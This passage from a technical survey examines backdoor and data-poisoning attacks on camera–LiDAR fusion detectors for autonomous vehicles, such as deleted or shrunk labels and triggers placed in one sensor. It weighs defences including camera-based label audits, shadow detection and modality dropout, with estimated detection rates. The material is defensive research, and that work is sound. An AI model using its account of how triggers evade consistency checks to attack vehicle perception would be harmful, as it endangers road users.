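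A check in the image can also miss a backdoor that moves a box instead of shrinking it. If a detector reports a car at *k* times its true distance in the same direction, the projected box shrinks by a factor of *k* in width and height, so its overlap with the camera box is about 1/*k*². A check that requires an overlap of 0.5 would accept any *k* up to about 1.41, such as a car 20 metres away that the detector reports at 28 metres. The LiDAR points make this backdoor easier to expose than the frustum attack, because the real points are still at 20 metres and there are no false points at 28 metres.

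In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) faked agreement between camera and LiDAR. In 400 KITTI scenes, they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points into the point cloud. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The success rate was 88% for cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83% for pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56.

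These numbers are weaker evidence about fusion than they seem. Khan and Hasan didn't test either insertion alone. The target was PointPillars, normally a LiDAR-only detector, so the false points might have been enough without the picture. The study also included no consistency check and no poisoning. It does show that someone who controls both inputs can make them line up in a simulation, and a check for box overlap alone would not flag the result.

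An attacker with a trigger in both sensors' data can make both detectors miss the car, so the check has no boxes to compare. But the car still reflects and blocks the laser, which leaves an empty area behind the car in the point cloud. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes searching for these shadows to find objects that a neural network has missed. The method needs only LiDAR data. It was developed for attacks without poisoning, but a disappearance backdoor would leave the same shadow.

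## Using the unpoisoned sensor during training

Before training, a developer can spend days checking whether camera and LiDAR agree, and a false flag takes someone only a few seconds to review. An attacker who poisons hundreds of frames also gives the developer hundreds of chances to find one. At run time, the same check has to finish in a fraction of a second, and a false alarm can make the vehicle brake.

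The developer can also compare the sensor data with the labels. If an attacker adds a trigger to the point cloud and falsifies the label, the unaltered image does not match that label.

### Auditing the labels with the camera

Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to some cars in the point clouds and has deleted or shrunk their boxes, as in *MOBA*. The images still show cars of normal size. A label audit searches for this mismatch in four steps:

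1. Run a trusted camera-only detector over every training image.
2. Project the labelled 3D boxes into the image and match them with the detector's boxes.
3. Flag each clearly visible car that has no labelled box, or whose labelled box overlaps too little with the detected one.
4. Rank the flags by the detector's confidence and have a person check them from the top, with the point cloud alongside.

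Most of this already exists for finding accidental labeling errors. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) showed that any trained image detector can score labels for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. *3EED* (2025) describes an annotation process that projects 3D boxes into the camera image, confirms the class of each one and flags conflicts for a person to fix. But that check starts from existing boxes and would miss a deleted one, so an audit for backdoors has to start from the cars in the image.

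For resizing attacks, the point cloud may expose a false label better than the image does. LiDAR points lie mostly on a car's outer surface, so when an attacker shrinks the box around its centre, most of them fall outside it. Counting the points just outside each labelled box could reveal this without a trained detector, even in a poisoned point cloud, because the trigger adds points but leaves the car's own in place. The count should use the points' 3D positions rather than the car's outline in the image, because some points inside that outline belong to a fence in front of the car or to the background behind its windows, as *AutoExpert* (2025) points out.

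### What the audit costs in false flags

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such audits find accidental labelling errors in KITTI. Crowd workers re-annotated all 7,481 labelled images, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Differences from the original labels counted as errors. Most of the audits used Grounding DINO, a general-purpose image detector.

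Checking every detection that disagreed with the labels found almost all the errors, but it produced about 230 flags per image, and only 1.78% of them were real errors. Checking only the most confident detections was far more practical. It found 62% of the errors, and 56.6% of its flags were real. More elaborate methods, including ObjectLab, did worse.

Many of these errors are small or partly hidden objects that KITTI's annotators left out. An attacker who wants a nearby car to vanish has to delete boxes around more conspicuous objects. For clearly visible objects, at least 40 pixels tall and with strong agreement on their class, 20.4% of the most confident flags marked real errors, and these flags caught 49% of the errors. About 6,900 of the 8,700 flags were false, slightly less than one per image. At ten seconds per flag, a person could check them all in about 24 hours.

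These rates give a rough estimate of how well an audit would catch poisoning. Suppose an attacker has falsified the label of one clearly visible car in 15% of KITTI's usual 3,712 training frames, which is 557 cars. If the audit finds 49% of them, about 273 of some 4,600 flags would be poisoned cars, or one in 17. The reviewer would have to distinguish these from honest mistakes, but the same odd cluster of points would appear on car after car, and a reviewer who noticed it could search the other frames for it.

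Noticing it is essential because removing only the flagged frames would leave about 7.7% of the training set poisoned. At similar poisoning rates, *MOBA* reports that its attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time on MVX-Net.

The 49% figure is probably too low for deleted boxes, since detectors tend to be most confident about large, unobstructed cars. It is probably too high for mild resizing, which can pass an overlap test during training as well as at run time.

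### Why the auditing detector needs clean training data

A detector that has learned the attacker's labels may agree with them. Accidental omissions in the labels seem to have a similar effect. Penquitt and colleagues tested YOLOv8-L, an image detector trained on KITTI's original labels. Its average precision was 74.7% against those labels but only 26.7% against the more complete ones, while Grounding DINO's rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. The researchers suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI are biased towards its original labels. A detector that has learned to ignore the objects annotators missed is of little use for finding them.

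If only the point clouds contain a trigger, the false labels should be little more than noise to a camera-only detector, so the developer could train one on some frames of the dataset and use it to audit the others. The two sets of frames would have to be separate because a network can memorise individual false labels. But the developer can't be sure that the images are clean, and if they also contain a trigger, the camera detector could learn to miss the same cars.

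Clean training data may therefore matter more than a clean sensor. A LiDAR-only detector never trained on the poisoned labels has no backdoor either, so it should often find a triggered car and flag its missing box. The camera is still the safer choice against a LiDAR trigger, because added points might confuse a LiDAR detector, even one without a backdoor.

Some general defences against poisoning also need trusted data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) notes that an earlier outlier-based method becomes much less effective without it. The paper's own method needs no trusted data and looks for the traces that poisoned samples leave in a network's activations. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) uses a clean set much smaller than the suspect dataset. It gives the clean samples random labels and mixes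 them into training, which makes it harder for the network to learn normal patterns but not the trigger.

Both methods are for classifiers, which give each input one label. Parsons and Li point out that it is unclear how to adapt such methods to a detector that outputs many boxes per frame.

### The closest tests so far

As of December 2026, no one seems to have tested a camera-based label audit against a backdoor. The closest LiDAR experiment looked for accidental labeling errors. *LMD* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) estimated the accuracy of each box from a LiDAR detector, using 90 measurements such as the box's size and the number of points inside it, then ranked the boxes that matched no label by this estimate.

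On nuScenes, 43 of the top 100 boxes revealed real annotation errors, compared with 6 when ranking by the detector's confidence and 3 in a random sample. On KITTI's images, however, Penquitt and colleagues got the best results by ranking on confidence, and MetaDetect, an image method that LMD builds on, did worse. The best way to rank flags apparently depends on the dataset and the detector, so the KITTI error rates may not hold elsewhere.

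A LiDAR audit would be the natural choice against an attack like *BadFusion*, which leaves the point clouds clean. However, LMD learns its accuracy estimates from labelled data, so those labels must also be clean.

### Poisoning that leaves the labels correct

A label audit cannot detect clean-label poisoning. In *Mirage* (June 2026), for example, the poisoned cars keep their boxes, so the image and the label agree. The attack reached a 73% success rate on PointPillars at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which required only 16 frames.

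It is unclear how much of this comes from the poisoning. A trigger of the same size with randomly placed points reached 42%, and both triggers made the detector lose at least 99% of the original pedestrians and cyclists. A dense ball of points around a person might have that effect on any detector, poisoned or not. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned PointPillars would settle the question, but the study doesn't seem to include this test. It also doesn't include a fused detector.

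Parsons and Li consider clean-label attacks more realistic because reviewers would catch falsified labels. Omissions in KITTI's labels give some reason to doubt that. Experts working with Penquitt and colleagues checked 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects, though this figure includes objects in areas that KITTI deliberately left unlabelled. Omissions are much rarer among clearly visible objects, so Parsons and Li's argument is stronger for the nearby cars that an attacker would most want to hide.

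The camera can still help against clean-label poisoning if the attacker has edited only the point clouds. The developer would check the point clouds directly against the images for clusters of points with no matching object. This might also expose the stealthier strategy that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, which adds fake clusters without boxes. A label audit would miss those clusters, because neither the image nor the label contains a car there. But if the attacker places a real object on the street, as *Mirage* describes, both sensors record it and their data won't conflict.

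### Training a network to depend less on one sensor

Modality dropout trains a network to work with either sensor alone by sometimes withholding the other's data. It probably doesn't protect against a trigger in one sensor, though this is an inference from how the method would treat poisoned frames, not a measured result.

Take a frame with a trigger in the point cloud and a deleted car box:

| Data that the network receives | Effect of the false label |
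|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | The network can learn the trigger, although the image shows a car |
| LiDAR only | The trigger and the false label are still paired, and no image contradicts them |
| Camera only | The trigger is absent, so the false label is noise |

In the toy detector used earlier, the trigger's weight *w* has to exceed 4 to hide a car when both sensors are present, but only 2 when the camera is missing. Training raises *w* in both cases. Dropout removes the trigger only when it removes the LiDAR data. If that happens in a fifth of the training steps, the network still receives the trigger four times out of five, and longer training can compensate for the missed exposures.

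Dropout could help indirectly by making the network better at detecting cars from images. If the camera's weight in the toy detector grew from 2 to 4, the trigger would need a weight above 6 when both sensors are present. A real network might avoid needing a larger trigger weight by learning to ignore the camera whenever the trigger appears.

A developer could also test a network trained with dropout by running it on the same frame with and without the LiDAR data. A car that appears only when the LiDAR data are removed would be suspicious. Most standard fused detectors can't be tested this way because they find almost nothing without LiDAR.

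Another approach is to train a network to recognise which input is wrong, as Yang and colleagues did with their three-input model, first presented in 2021. Their results for cars in KITTI show how large the effect can be. The table gives average precision for 2D boxes at medium difficulty, with at most one input under attack:

| Fusion method | No attack | Image attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
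|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Earlier robust method | 89.4% | 57.2% | 46.5% | 41.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 90.6% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Attacked input left out | – | 90.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |

The method came within about five points of a network that leaves out the attacked input, but scored about three points lower on clean data. It identified the altered input at least 93.5% of the time.

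This success depended on conditions that poisoning removes. The networks that process each input had trained on clean data and were frozen while the fusion layers trained on altered inputs with correct labels. Poisoned labels would instead train the fusion layers to rely on the triggered input.

A developer with some trusted data could try using the method to repair a poisoned model. It retrained only about 3% of the KITTI model's parameters, so the trusted dataset might not have to be very large. But the frozen networks would come from the poisoned training run and might distort the triggered car's features too badly for the fusion layers to correct.

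The newer training methods described earlier, such as the one in *MambaFusion* (2026), mainly prepare detectors for missing sensor data. Poisoning is a different problem because the misleading data come with a label that supports them.

### Defences tried on the published attacks

In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues tried three general-purpose defences on the poisoned MVX-Net. None of them used the clean point cloud to check the image or the label:

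| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28% | 88.65% |
| Random noise added to the images | 94.94% | 89.29% |
| JPEG compression to 60% quality | 94.98% | 89.95% |
| Strong regularization, then fine-tuning | 93.05% | 87.22% |

Noise and compression mainly damage fine detail, which BadFusion's trigger has little of. The regularization defence first pushes the network's weights far from their original values, then trains the network further to restore its accuracy. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't specify whether this further training used clean data. If it used the poisoned set, the network could have relearned the backdoor.

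Zhang and colleagues tried a more effective defence against their LiDAR attack, adding training frames in which correctly labelled cars had objects on their roofs. When they added as many of these frames as there were poisoned ones, the attack success rate fell from 94% to 77%, or to 72% if the objects were shaped like the trigger. The developer had to guess what the trigger looked like, and the network could still distinguish the real trigger from the guesses.

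A label audit would remove some of that guesswork, because the frames it finds contain the actual trigger. Correcting the labels on these frames may therefore be better than discarding them. If the audit discards 49% of the poisoned frames, every remaining triggered car still has a false label, and the network can learn to give such cars a confidence near zero. If it corrects the labels instead, 49% of triggered cars have a correct box. Unless the network memorises individual frames, it then minimises the usual logarithmic loss by giving triggered cars a confidence of about 0.49, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would still report them. Training the same detector once with the flagged frames removed and once with their labels corrected would test this.
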